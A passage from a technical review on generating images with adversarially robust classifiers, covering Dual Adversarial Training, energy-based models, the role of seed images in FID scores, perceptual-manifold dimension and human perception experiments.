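| Class score alone | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| Class score plus log p(x) | 9.80 | 55.91 |

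The results are in the predicted order, but their FIDs differ by at most 0.8 points. If this classifier had learned a good log p(x), reversing the sign of that term should have made a much bigger difference. The paper compares its IS of 9.80 with the 7.5 that Santurkar and colleagues reported. But the same classifier scored 9.26 with the old rule in the new experiments, so 1.8 of the 2.3 points came from other search settings.

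Wang and colleagues also trained a robust network without labels, by teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph and different features to different photographs, even under attack. To generate pictures, they adjusted a batch of random seeds so that their features spread apart. The FID was 40.3 with a ResNet-50 and 36.4 with the smaller ResNet-18, both much better than the 55.9 of the classifier trained with labels. A robust network's ability to generate images apparently doesn't depend on learning the boundaries between named classes.

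Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, measured how attacks change the marginal energy. Untargeted attacks produced pictures with much lower energy than the original photographs, and targeted attacks raised the energy. Both results agree with the formula for the loss. The untargeted result is also a reason to be cautious about reading p(x) from a robust classifier, because a model of photographs should not assign an attacked photograph a higher probability than the original. Synthesis uses targeted attacks, so this suggests that it lowers the classifier's own p(x).

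Mirza and colleagues also found that robust classifiers differ considerably in how well they generate images, and proposed WEAT, a version of adversarial training that uses energy to weight the training images. A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, describes a method that starts the search from the main directions in which photographs of a class vary and uses the energy to decide when to stop. It reports that robust classifiers used as generators can trade quality against variety only to a limited extent.

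Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offered an explanation that doesn't use p(x). Real photographs occupy a tiny, roughly surface-like part of the space of all possible pictures. Any small change to a photograph has a part that runs along this surface, such as a slightly longer ear, and a part that leaves it, such as static. If a classifier's output changes a lot in response to the first part and only a little in response to the second, its gradient must point mostly along the surface, and following it produces changes that look natural. They call this property off-manifold robustness, and found that classifiers with more of it had gradients more like those of a generative model.

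This explanation fits the mathematics better than the claim that adversarial training learns p(x), since it concerns the gradient of p(y|x), which the adversarial loss does control. It also accounts for how too much robustness can hurt. A classifier that also ignores changes along the surface loses some of the signal, which may be why Rouhsedaghat and colleagues got blurry objects from highly robust networks. But like the flat-energy explanation, it doesn't explain the early steps from a random seed.

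### Dual Adversarial Training

If adversarial training leaves the marginal energy open, one can add a loss that settles it. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, do this in a method called Dual Adversarial Training (DAT). One loss is ordinary adversarial training. The other asks the network to tell real photographs x from generated pictures $\hat{x}$, using the marginal energy as the test:

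$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\log \sigma(-E(x)) - \log\left(1 - \sigma(-E(\hat{x}))\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Here σ(−E) is the probability that a picture is real. Adding g(x) to all the class scores would change this loss, so g(x) can no longer be chosen freely.

The generated pictures, which Yin and colleagues call contrastive samples, come from the classifier itself:

1. Take an unrelated photograph. For CIFAR-10 these came from the 80 million tiny photographs that RATIO also uses, and for ImageNet from 300,000 pictures in the Open Images collection whose labels match no ImageNet class.
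2. Draw a class at random.
3. Take T gradient steps of fixed length that raise the score of that class, with no limit on the total change.
4. Use the result as $\hat{x}$ in the generative loss, and update the weights on both losses together.

The third step is image synthesis, similar to the method of Santurkar and colleagues. Suppose PGD turns a photograph of a teapot into a spaniel with three eyes and grainy fur. Ordinary adversarial training never produces such a picture, because it differs from every photograph by far more than the training budget allows. DAT treats the picture as a fake, and the next update makes grain and extra eyes raise the energy. A GAN also trains on fakes, but a separate generator produces them.

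DAT's loss is also more stable than JEM's. In its gradient, each contrastive sample has the weight σ(−E), which is close to zero once the network classifies the sample as fake with high confidence. At an energy of 5, for example, the weight is 0.7%. JEM's gradient has no such weight, so the gap between the energies of real and contrastive samples can grow without limit.

*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) introduced the idea of learning an energy function from attacked, unrelated photographs. Its method uses no class labels and needs an explicit penalty on large gradients to stay stable. In DAT, adversarial training of the classifier replaces that penalty. Building on an earlier proof, Yin and colleagues argue that this training limits how much any small change to an image can affect the class scores, and so limits the length of each score's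 gradient. On ImageNet, gradients stayed bounded when the classification loss used attacked photographs, and grew by orders of magnitude when it used unaltered ones.

Training runs in two stages. The first is plain adversarial training, which one can skip by downloading an existing robust classifier. The second adds the generative loss. Batch normalisation made this loss oscillate, so Yin and colleagues froze the normalisation statistics at their values from the first stage. The second stage takes about three quarters of one pass through ImageNet for a ResNet-50. They estimate that this stage adds 5% to 36% to the computation on ImageNet.

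The two losses also use training images with different levels of distortion. Heavy distortions help robust classification, but an energy function trained on them would treat distorted images as normal. On CIFAR-10, adding the generative loss with heavy distortions improved FID from 33.0 to 15.4, and using milder distortions for that loss lowered it to 9.1. By comparison, Yin and colleagues list 30.7 for WEAT and 22.0 for RATIO.

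### Accuracy against image quality

The ImageNet experiments at 256 × 256 pixels used a ResNet-50, the wider WRN-50-4, and ConvNeXt-L, a newer design. Increasing the number of contrastive steps, T, improves the images but lowers classification accuracy.

| Network | T | Accuracy before → after stage 2 | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2 budget 3) before → after | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 64.91% → 61.31% | 39.96% → 39.96% | 6.87 |
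| ResNet-50 | 30 | 64.91% → 55.96% | 39.96% → 37.14% | 5.28 |
| WRN-50-4 | 30 | 71.25% → 64.45% | 45.86% → 45.84% | 6.23 |
| WRN-50-4 | 65 | 71.25% → 58.78% | 45.86% → 40.74% | 4.94 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 110 | 78.25% → 75.78% | 33.38% → 56.40% | 3.29 |

An FID of 3.29 is far better than the 36.0 that the robust classifiers of 2019 scored on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-L also loses the least accuracy, about 2.5 points, while the other networks lose up to 12. Its robustness appears to improve because the downloaded classifier had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the second stage switched to the ℓ2 attacks that the table tests. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 51.9%.

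Yin and colleagues suggest that improving the pictures makes the network less robust because the generative loss pulls its shared features towards the distribution of real photographs, and those features are not the best ones for withstanding attacks. Changing the weights on the losses adjusts this balance. On CIFAR-10, it moved FID between 8.8 and 10.0 and accuracy between 91.2% and 92.5%.

The norm still affects how the pictures look, though FID barely reflects the difference. A ConvNeXt-L trained and sampled with ℓ∞ steps reached an FID of 4.11, not far behind, but its pictures were grainy, with scattered bright pixels. An ℓ∞ step changes every pixel value by the same amount, however little each contributes, so nothing keeps smooth areas smooth.

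The FID scores warrant some caution because Yin and colleagues kept the version of each network that had the best FID during training, and also searched for the number of generation steps. The generated images have Inception Scores of 310 for ConvNeXt-L and up to 358 for WRN-50-4, higher than those of training photographs. Yin and colleagues attribute this to PGD directly optimising a classifier's confidence. DAT therefore still has some of the exaggeration of earlier methods, but not their poor FID.

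### Better counterfactuals

A classifier trained this way can be used to explain its own decisions through small image edits, without a diffusion model. Yin and colleagues edited photographs towards other classes with DAT and with RATIO, and computed FID separately for each target class. At a synthesis budget of 8, RATIO's edits reached an average confidence of 0.89 and an FID of 43.18. DAT reached a similar confidence at a budget of 4, with an FID of 25.53.

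The same confidence doesn't reflect quite the same evidence in each model, because RATIO is trained to be less confident on unusual pictures. It may therefore need a larger edit to reach the same 0.89, which has more chance of going wrong. Even so, the gap is wide. Because the edits use no helper network, they also avoid the ambiguity that Väth and colleagues found in diffusion edits.

### Which pictures are possible, and how common they are

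DAT learns less about photographs than JEM is designed to learn. If the search for contrastive samples always found the picture with the lowest energy, and photographs of goldfish in bowls had lower energy than photographs of goldfish in ponds, every search would end at a photograph of a bowl. The generative loss would then raise the energy of the bowl photographs until the difference was gone. Training would settle only when all real photographs had the same energy, with σ(−E) = ½ and so E = 0, and all other pictures had an energy of zero or more. Yin and colleagues conclude that the network learns the support of the data, meaning which pictures can occur, but not how often they occur.

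Yin, Li and Rohde had seen this in a two-dimensional experiment. Their data points formed a bell-shaped cloud, dense in the middle and thin at the edges, but the trained network gave a value close to ½ throughout the cloud. When they started all the searches from one corner, false low-energy regions remained elsewhere because no search had passed through them. This explains the preference for varied starting photographs.

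Real searches stop after a fixed number of steps and rarely find the lowest energy. Yin and colleagues think this keeps the pictures varied in practice, since different starting photographs end at different pictures. The good FID partly supports this, because a generator that drew only bowls would have the wrong mean and covariance. But the proportions of different kinds of picture then depend on the starting photographs and the length of the search, and nothing in the energy function would correct them.

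The theory also implies that, with E = 0, the exponentiated class scores of a real photograph add up to one, and each score should equal the logarithm of the true class probability. Such a classifier would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the photographs it labels with 80% confidence would have the right label. The usual measure of how far a classifier is from perfect calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

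| Calibration error | Adversarial training only | DAT, fewer steps | DAT, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 34.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the error fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 4.2% to 18.4%. So DAT makes a classifier more overconfident on harder datasets, the opposite of JEM's effect. This may be partly because the proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

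The energy can also be used to detect images unlike those the classifier was trained on. It separates CIFAR-10 photographs from pure noise almost without error. But when a CIFAR-10 photograph is paired with a photograph of a house number, the CIFAR-10 photograph has the lower energy only 80% of the time, while the classifier's ordinary confidence ranks the pair correctly 96% of the time. The energy seems better at detecting images that don't look like photographs at all than at detecting photographs of other subjects.

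### Starting from a photograph

When DAT generates a picture, it starts from an unrelated photograph, just as it does in training. ConvNeXt-L then takes 36 steps of size 8, which can cover a distance of 288, about seven times the 2019 synthesis budget. That is enough to change nearly everything in the picture, but the starting photograph still contributes realistic light, texture and composition that a random seed lacks. Before any steps are taken, the starting photographs already have an FID of 44.5 against ImageNet.

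DAT needs few auxiliary photographs for training. Using 1,000 instead of 300,000 raised a ResNet-50's FID at 224 × 224 pixels only from 6.6 to about 7. On CIFAR-10, DAT can work without them. Starting both training and generation from random noise instead of photographs raised the FID from 7.6 to 12.0 and slightly improved accuracy, but the search needed twice as many steps, each four times as long. Yin and colleagues report no such experiment on ImageNet.

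Lee and colleagues point out this dependence in their October 2026 paper on the Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM), which generates ImageNet pictures without auxiliary photographs. Like JEM, TEM is trained to lower the energy of real pictures and raise the energy of its own Langevin samples. It uses no adversarial training, and it isn't a classifier, because it takes the class as an input and outputs only an energy.

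Two pretrained networks make the task easier. An autoencoder compresses each 256 × 256 picture into 4,096 numbers, about a fiftieth of the number of pixel values, so the search runs in a far smaller space. TEM also learns to match the features of DINOv2, a vision network. In a small version of the model, matching them on real pictures alone improved FID from 42.8 to 19.9. Matching them on generated pictures as well improved it only to 36.6, presumably because DINOv2's features carry little information about half-formed images.

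The largest TEM has an FID of 3.82 after 60 steps. Only the first 5,000 searches in the evaluation start from pure noise, and later ones continue from pictures that earlier searches produced. The effect of a longer search is familiar:

| TEM, steps | IS | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 106.0 | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 176.2 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 221.1 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

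Beyond 60 steps, the pictures become more typical of their class and less varied, so IS keeps rising while FID gets worse. This is the same overshoot as in the one-dimensional example, though this model's training does include p(x). Lowering the energy for long enough leads to the most probable pictures, which are not a representative sample of photographs.

### Hybrids and specialised generators

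Another hybrid, EB-JDAT (2026), extends JEM by including adversarial examples in the distribution that the model learns, to give similar energies to photographs, their attacked copies and generated pictures. EGC, a diffusion model that also classifies, is more accurate than DAT on ImageNet but much easier to attack. The table below combines figures that Yin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues list for ImageNet at 256 × 256. VAR builds a picture from coarse to fine. SiT is a flow model, and the version in the table has features aligned to DINOv2 and uses classifier-free guidance.

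| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Parameters (millions) | Steps per picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT, ConvNeXt-L | 75.8% | 56.4% | 198 | 36 | 3.29 |
| EGC | 78.9% | 13.6% | 543 | 1,000 | 6.05 |
| TEM, largest | – | – | 609 | 60 | 3.82 |
| VAR-d16 | – | – | 310 | 10 | 3.30 |
| VAR-d30 | – | – | 2,000 | 10 | 1.92 |
| SiT-XL/2 | – | – | 675 | 250 | 1.42 |

DAT matches the smaller VAR with fewer parameters, and Yin and colleagues estimate that it generates images about five times as fast as LDM-4, a well-known diffusion model with an FID of 3.60. The strongest specialised generators have clearly better FIDs than DAT, and the generator that Yang and colleagues trained directly on FID has the best, at 0.72. None of these generators classifies photographs, let alone under adversarial attack. DAT's 3.29 is also the only result in the table that relies on real photographs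 during generation, so it is hard to say how much its FID understates the gap to the best generators.

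## How much of the image comes from the classifier

A picture made by gradient ascent depends on the network's weights, but also on the seed image, such as the photographs from which Dual Adversarial Training starts, and on the rules of the search. Santurkar and colleagues credited the weights. They wrote that when an image is changed until its label flips, the appearance of visible features of the new class is "unique to robust classifiers". They also left out the smoothing and penalties used in earlier work, which limits how much the search rules can add to the image.

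### The missing comparison

Reviewer 3 of the NeurIPS paper by Santurkar and colleagues objected that standard networks can also be used to generate images. The reviewer linked to a 2017 article on feature visualisation by Chris Olah and others, who make pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. The reviewer judged these pictures, made with networks that had no adversarial training, to be in many ways better than the paper's. Olah and others write in the article's opening, reproduced in lecture slides by Koop (2021), that "remarkably simple methods can produce high-quality visualizations". Reviewer 3 added that even the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks of the time were not very robust, and asked whether anyone could tell their pictures from those of a standard network.

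Reviewer 2 wanted to see pictures made with a standard network for the opposite reason. This reviewer expected them to look poor and thought the contrast would illustrate the paper's main point.

Judging by Reviewer 3's response, Santurkar and colleagues replied that their images were better than the linked ones. The reviewer could see why they thought so, but then raised a concern about the seeds, which were drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class rather than from plain noise. The reviewer was confident that this had improved the results. Reviewer 3 did not claim that a standard network given the same seeds would match the robust one, and complained only of having to guess how it would do.

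The meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper and called the evidence conclusive, but advised Santurkar and colleagues to add a standard network for completeness. Neither the published text nor the longer version with appendices includes one.

Answering Reviewer 3 requires testing a robust network and a standard one, each started from the Gaussian seeds and from plain noise. The paper reports only one of these four experiments. Tsipras and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of network starting from photographs, and only the robust ones produced features of another class. This is good evidence that adversarial training changes what plain gradient steps produce, but it doesn't show how much the Gaussian seeds contributed to the generated images.

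### Photographs as seeds

Yin and colleagues provide some figures on seeds from their baseline for Dual Adversarial Training. They generated ImageNet pictures with three ordinary robust classifiers, which had gone through adversarial training but not the second, generative stage. Each picture started from an unrelated photograph, and the search raised the score of the target class in steps of size 8.

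| Ordinary robust classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2 budget 3) | Steps | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 40.0% | 13 | 286.2 | 15.12 |
| WRN-50-4 | 71.3% | 45.9% | 12 | 260.2 | 37.33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.3% | 33.4% | 0 | 27.3 | 44.46 |

With zero steps, the ConvNeXt-L "samples" must be the starting photographs. The IS of 27.3 fits this, because steps that successfully added ImageNet classes should have raised it far higher. Yin and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose the number of steps for each network by grid search, but they don't say there which measure they optimised. If it was FID, no number of steps they tried gave a better FID than the untouched photographs.

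The seeds alone therefore have an FID of 44.46, surprisingly close to the 36.0 of the 2019 samples, even though none of the photographs shows the class assigned to it. FID can't detect this mismatch because it pools all the images and ignores their labels, so a photograph of a giraffe counts the same whether it is labelled "goldfish" or anything else.

The formula shows why photographs have such a head start. Suppose that Inception's 2,048 features fell into two uncorrelated groups, one that responds to how photographs look in general (lighting, focus, natural texture) and one that responds to the subject. FID would then split into a sum:

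$$\mathrm{FID} = \mathrm{FID}_{\text{look}} + \mathrm{FID}_{\text{subject}}$$

When the starting image is a photograph, whatever it shows, the first term is already low and the classifier only has to reduce the second, but from a random seed it has to reduce both. Real features don't separate neatly into these two terms, but the split also suggests why more steps can make the result worse. Each step may add features of the class, which lower the second term, but also grain or harsh edges, which raise the first.

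For ConvNeXt-L, the harm apparently outweighed the benefit from the start, perhaps because of a mismatch in norms. The network was trained against ℓ∞ changes of at most 4 grey levels per value, but the search took ℓ2 steps, which can change a few pixels by much more. Yin and colleagues don't report testing the network with ℓ∞ steps, which might produce better images.

The gap between the other two networks is harder to explain. Both were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. WRN-50-4 is more accurate and more robust, but its FID is 22 points worse than the other network's and only 7 points better than that of the untouched photographs. Neither accuracy nor robustness on real photographs seems to predict the quality of the images a classifier produces.

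Comparing the ResNet-50 with its 2019 predecessor gives a rough estimate of how much the seeds contribute. The 2019 ImageNet classifier was also a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3, but it started from Gaussian seeds and scored an FID of 36.0, while the later network started from photographic seeds and scored 15.12. The seeds probably account for much of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it, because the later network also labels 65% of photographs correctly instead of 45%, and its number of steps was tuned. Resolution matters little, since an ordinary robust ResNet-50 at 224 × 224, the size used in 2019, still scored 15.97.

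The classifier's weights still matter when the seeds are good. Unaltered seed photographs had an FID of 44.46, and ConvNeXt-L, after Dual Adversarial Training, reached 3.29 starting from photographs from the same source. But an FID from photographic seeds means little unless the seeds' own FID is reported with it. No ImageNet FID exists for the Gaussian seeds of 2019.

### Changing the search instead of the network

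Reviewer 3's first point, that standard networks can generate images with the right search method, has held up well. The clearest example is CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. A plain search over pixels with CLIP produces only static, but *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) gets natural-looking images from it without adversarial training by optimising at many resolutions at once.

In its simplest form, the idea is to write the picture as a sum of layers:

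$$x = \sum_r U_r(z_r)$$

Here $z_r$ is a small picture at resolution r, and $U_r$ enlarges it to full size. The search adjusts all the layers together. Changing one pixel of a coarse layer changes a block of the final picture, so the gradient for that pixel is the sum of the gradients across the block.

Summing the gradient over many pixels favours broad shapes over static. Suppose the gradient at every pixel in a region has a useful part of 0.05, which would make the region slightly bluer, and a random part with a standard deviation of 1. At a single pixel, the random part is typically 20 times as large as the useful part. Over a block of 32 × 32 pixels, the useful parts add up to 51, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 32. The coarse layers can therefore follow a signal that is too weak to detect at any one pixel. In the toy model of adversarial training, averaging many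 weak features in the same way made a classifier fragile, but here it improves the pictures that the search produces.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* reports that its method handles generation, controlled changes, reconstruction, style transfer and inpainting, much the same range as the 2019 toolkit. CLIP's weights must contain much information about what things look like, because the search has no photographs to copy. But the layers also build in a bias toward large, smooth structures, which real photographs also have. Adversarial training puts a similar bias into a classifier's weights.

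Running the same search on a network with random weights would help separate the two contributions, as it did for diffusion counterfactuals. If that search produced smooth blobs with no recognisable subject, the subject in CLIP's pictures would have to come from its learned weights.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* suggests that adversarial examples may be "a symptom of optimization that ignores natural image structure", not a basic limit of the networks. This is a fair explanation of why plain gradient ascent produces noise, but it is less convincing for adversarial examples, because an attacker can choose any optimization method. A network that produces good images with one method can still mislabel a photograph altered with another, and only changing the network or how it is used prevents that.

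There is also another way to make a network robust. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the picture:

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta)\right], \qquad \nabla_x \bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\nabla_x f(x+\delta)\right]$$

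with δ drawn from a Gaussian. The average changes slowly as the picture changes, so one can prove that small perturbations will not alter the label. Kaur and colleagues found that gradients of smoothed classifiers also produce visible features of the target class. This supports the view that such gradients come with robustness in general and not with adversarial training in particular.

The second equation complicates that conclusion. Each step along the gradient of a smoothed classifier averages the underlying network's gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and this averaging is also a way to improve a search. One can describe the same computation as a plain search on a robust classifier or as a regularised search on a less robust one, so the boundary between the network and the search is partly a matter of definition.

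### Everything a network labels "cat"

Most tests of gradient ascent judge a classifier by the pictures that one search finds. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class c, which they call its perceptual manifold:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c\,|\,x) > p_0\}$$

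For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072 and the threshold $p_0$ is 90%. Each sample starts as uniform noise and follows the gradient of the log-probability of the class, with every value kept between 0 and 1, until the probability passes the threshold. This is repeated up to a million times to measure how many directions the resulting pictures vary in.

Their main measure is the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions. Then

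$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If all 3,072 variances are equal, the ratio is 3,072, and if only one is nonzero, it is 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because the first direction has most of the variance. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. When the dimension is high, the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. This measure underestimates high dimensions unless there are an enormous number of samples.

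For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 in every class, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 20 for the neighbour method. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's ratio exceeded 135,000 both for real descriptions and for a meaningless string of letters.

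These figures support the explanation that Nguyen and colleagues gave for their fooling images in 2014, that a class takes up far more of image space than its photographs do.

### What the dimension measures

The figure of 3,060 owes a lot to where the search starts. A million pictures of pure uniform noise, before any search, would have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{3{,}072}{1 + 3{,}072/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}063$$

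where the denominator corrects for the limited number of samples. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 131,000. A standard network needs so small a change to label noise "cat" that the samples are still almost exactly the original noise, and their dimension is the dimension of noise.

The finding for standard networks still holds, because if nearly every noise picture is very close to one that the network confidently labels "cat", such pictures must be spread throughout the space. But the ratio describes only the pictures at which this particular search stops, not the whole set of confident "cat" pictures. In the strict mathematical sense, that set has the full 3,072 dimensions for any network, however robust, because a picture with a probability above 90% stays above 90% when its pixels change by a small enough amount.

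People would also recognise a cat under a layer of noise, but counting such images in the human category adds little to its 10 or 20 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. If pixel values vary across photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding clearly visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13. The noise is spread over many directions and adds little variance to any of them.

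The threshold is a bigger problem for comparing networks. When standard networks label a photograph correctly, they often give that label a probability of 95% or more. Robust networks usually give it 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 90% excludes many real photographs of cats from their "cat" sets. This could make a robust network's set smaller for reasons unrelated to what the pictures look like. Setting the threshold separately for each network, at its typical confidence on photographs, would test this. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6, but photographs reach only about 0.3 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches 0.25.

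### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues took 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and compared their participation ratios with their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8 grey levels. More robust networks had lower ratios. For the most robust ones, the ratio averaged about 250 over the ten classes, which is a twelfth of the standard network's ratio but still 25 times that of photographs.

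The search also moved further from the starting noise for the networks with the lowest ratios. The squared ℓ2 distance to the first confident picture was about 600 for these networks, compared with close to zero for standard ones. Two unrelated noise pictures are on average 512 apart by the same measure, so little of the starting picture may remain by the end. Distances were slightly shorter when the search started from photographs, but the ranking of the networks was much the same.

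A toy model shows why dimension and distance should be related. Salvatore and colleagues replace the class with a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions, centred at a random point. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, each of which adds a sixth. With D = 3,072, the term is 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. The second term adds distance if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the picture in the remaining directions. They infer that a network can't be truly robust until its classes have far fewer dimensions, since a set that fills the space is close to every photograph.

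The correlation across the 18 networks supports this, but the method itself produces part of it. Each sample is noise plus the changes the search adds. If the search adds almost nothing, the ratio has to stay near that of noise, and it can fall only when the search makes large changes that many samples share. Both quantities may therefore reflect how much the search has to change the noise when a network is robust. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. Training one that way and checking whether it became more robust would be a stronger test.

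Salvatore and colleagues also show samples from four of the networks:

| Accuracy under attack | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | about 3,060 |
| 43.2% | none | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| 60.0% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.1% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

For the last two networks, the table lists only the ratios of the recognisable classes. Even the most robust of the four networks produced recognisable samples for three of the ten classes. On ImageNet, where the threshold was 80%, samples from the most robust networks showed distinct textures, clusters of colour and parts of objects, but apparently not whole objects.

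The second row may be the most surprising. Its network withstands 43% of strong attacks, far more than a standard one, but its samples from plain noise still look like noise. Adversarial training evidently doesn't guarantee recognisable pictures from every starting point.

### What the Gaussian seeds supplied

These results cover two of the four experiments needed to answer Reviewer 3's questions. Starting from plain noise, a standard network produces static, and robust networks usually produce something close to it. The 2019 samples, which started from Gaussian seeds, were recognisable across many classes, which raises the question of what those seeds had that plain noise lacks.

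Salvatore and colleagues compared samples from classifiers with real photographs in two ways. In photographs, broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones, and power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. Samples from standard networks have the flat spectrum of white noise, while in samples from robust networks power falls with frequency, but less steeply than in photographs. The main directions in which robust networks' samples vary also matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

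A Gaussian fitted to photographs has their covariance, except in the finest detail, so seeds drawn from it already vary in the same main directions as photographs and are strongest in broad patterns. The classifier then only has to turn patches of plausible colour into an animal. Reviewer 3's guess that the seeds improved the results looks right.

However, the comparison isn't exact. The RobustBench networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the 2019 ones against ℓ2 attacks, which tend to give smoother pictures. Santurkar and colleagues also took all 60 steps whatever the probability, while Salvatore and colleagues stopped at the first picture above 90%, so some of their samples may contain the beginnings of an animal under noise that further steps would have removed. Running the 2019 classifier from uniform noise for 60 steps would show how much the seeds mattered.

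### What one good sample proves

If the search produces a convincing picture of a deer, we know that the network's "deer" set contains such a picture and that the search can reach it from that seed. We learn almost nothing about what else the set contains. As a crude illustration, suppose that each effective dimension allows two choices. The ten dimensions measured for photographs would then allow about a thousand pictures, while the 80 dimensions of the best "deer" class above would allow about 10²⁴. Natural pictures could therefore be as rare as one in 10²¹, even in a class whose samples look right. The participation ratio isn't a literal count of choices, but a small difference in dimension can mean an enormous difference in volume.

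Drawing more samples from the same seed distribution doesn't help much. Fifty thousand good pictures from Gaussian seeds are good evidence that the next Gaussian seed will also work, but they give no evidence about images that a search from such seeds never reaches. A person who wants to fool the classifier will look among those images.

Bad samples are equally limited as evidence. If a search from uniform noise produces static, that doesn't show that the class contains only static, since real photographs belong to it as well. It also doesn't show that classifiers cannot learn to generate images from noise. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with searches from uniform noise, and it produced recognisable pictures of all ten classes from such noise.

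## What people see in the images

People have to judge whether a sample is recognisable, and in most of the experiments so far the researchers did this themselves. In the surveys of corrected images, outsiders mainly chose which of two pictures looked better. A stricter test is to show people a picture without telling them what it should be, ask them to name it, and compare their answers with the classifier's.

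### Changing what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to assign each one to one of the nine Restricted ImageNet classes. ("ANN" stands for artificial neural network.) Most of the pictures were photographs that PGD had altered using the gradients of a ResNet-50. Gaziv and colleagues compared four of these ResNet-50s: a standard one and three robust ones with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

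In the first experiment, PGD only had to move the guide's prediction away from the correct class. With the guide trained at a budget of 3 and a synthesis budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers did not name the original animal. Changes of the same size made with the standard guide had very little effect. A viewer guessing at random among nine labels would also miss the original class 89% of the time, so the 90% is less informative than it looks.

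The second experiment is more informative because it used PGD to push images toward a chosen class. At the same synthesis budget, people picked that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Neither the standard guide nor blending in a real photograph of the target class had a targeted effect. Blending failed because a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

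Gaziv and colleagues call 30 a small change because random noise of that size hardly affects what people recognise. But it is ten times the guide's training budget and not far below the 40 that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate whole pictures. Spread evenly, it comes to 20 grey levels per value. Random noise is also a poor comparison, because in a space of 150,528 dimensions a random change of length 30 typically moves the picture only 0.08 along any one direction, whereas PGD can put most of its budget into directions that matter. The altered pictures are better described as partly repainted than as optical illusions.

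Researchers cannot run PGD on a human visual system, so Gaziv and colleagues compared people's sensitivity with that of a second robust network, which PGD had not targeted either. This network was trained in the same way as the targeted one, but from a different random start. People needed a change about twice as large as the second network did for the same effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

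How the guide was trained mattered more. Guides trained with a budget of 1 affected people less than those trained with a budget of 3, and guides trained with a budget of 10 needed somewhat larger changes than those trained with 3 to disrupt recognition. Guides trained against ℓ∞ attacks had significantly weaker targeted effects than those trained against ℓ2 attacks.

The method also worked on photographs from other sources. People chose the target class 51% of the time when the search started from photographs of the same nine classes from a different style of collection, and 55% when it started from arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. Gaziv and colleagues could also target nine new animal classes without training a new classifier, by moving a picture's internal features towards the average for 60 photographs of the new class. This worked less well on average. Targeting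 two classes at once often produced one picture with recognisable features of both.

Starting from uniform noise gave the highest rate, 70%, even though the pictures for some classes were often unconvincing. This could happen because viewers had to choose one of the nine labels. When crab features are added to a photograph of a dog, viewers can still see the dog, but in noise even a faint suggestion of claws may be the best clue available.

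This experiment is close to the one missing from the 2019 work on synthesis because it uses a ResNet-50 with the same training budget of 3 and no Gaussian seed. It suggests that such a network can produce some features of a class by itself, although a correct choice among nine labels doesn't show that the image is good.

### Teaching people with exaggerated features

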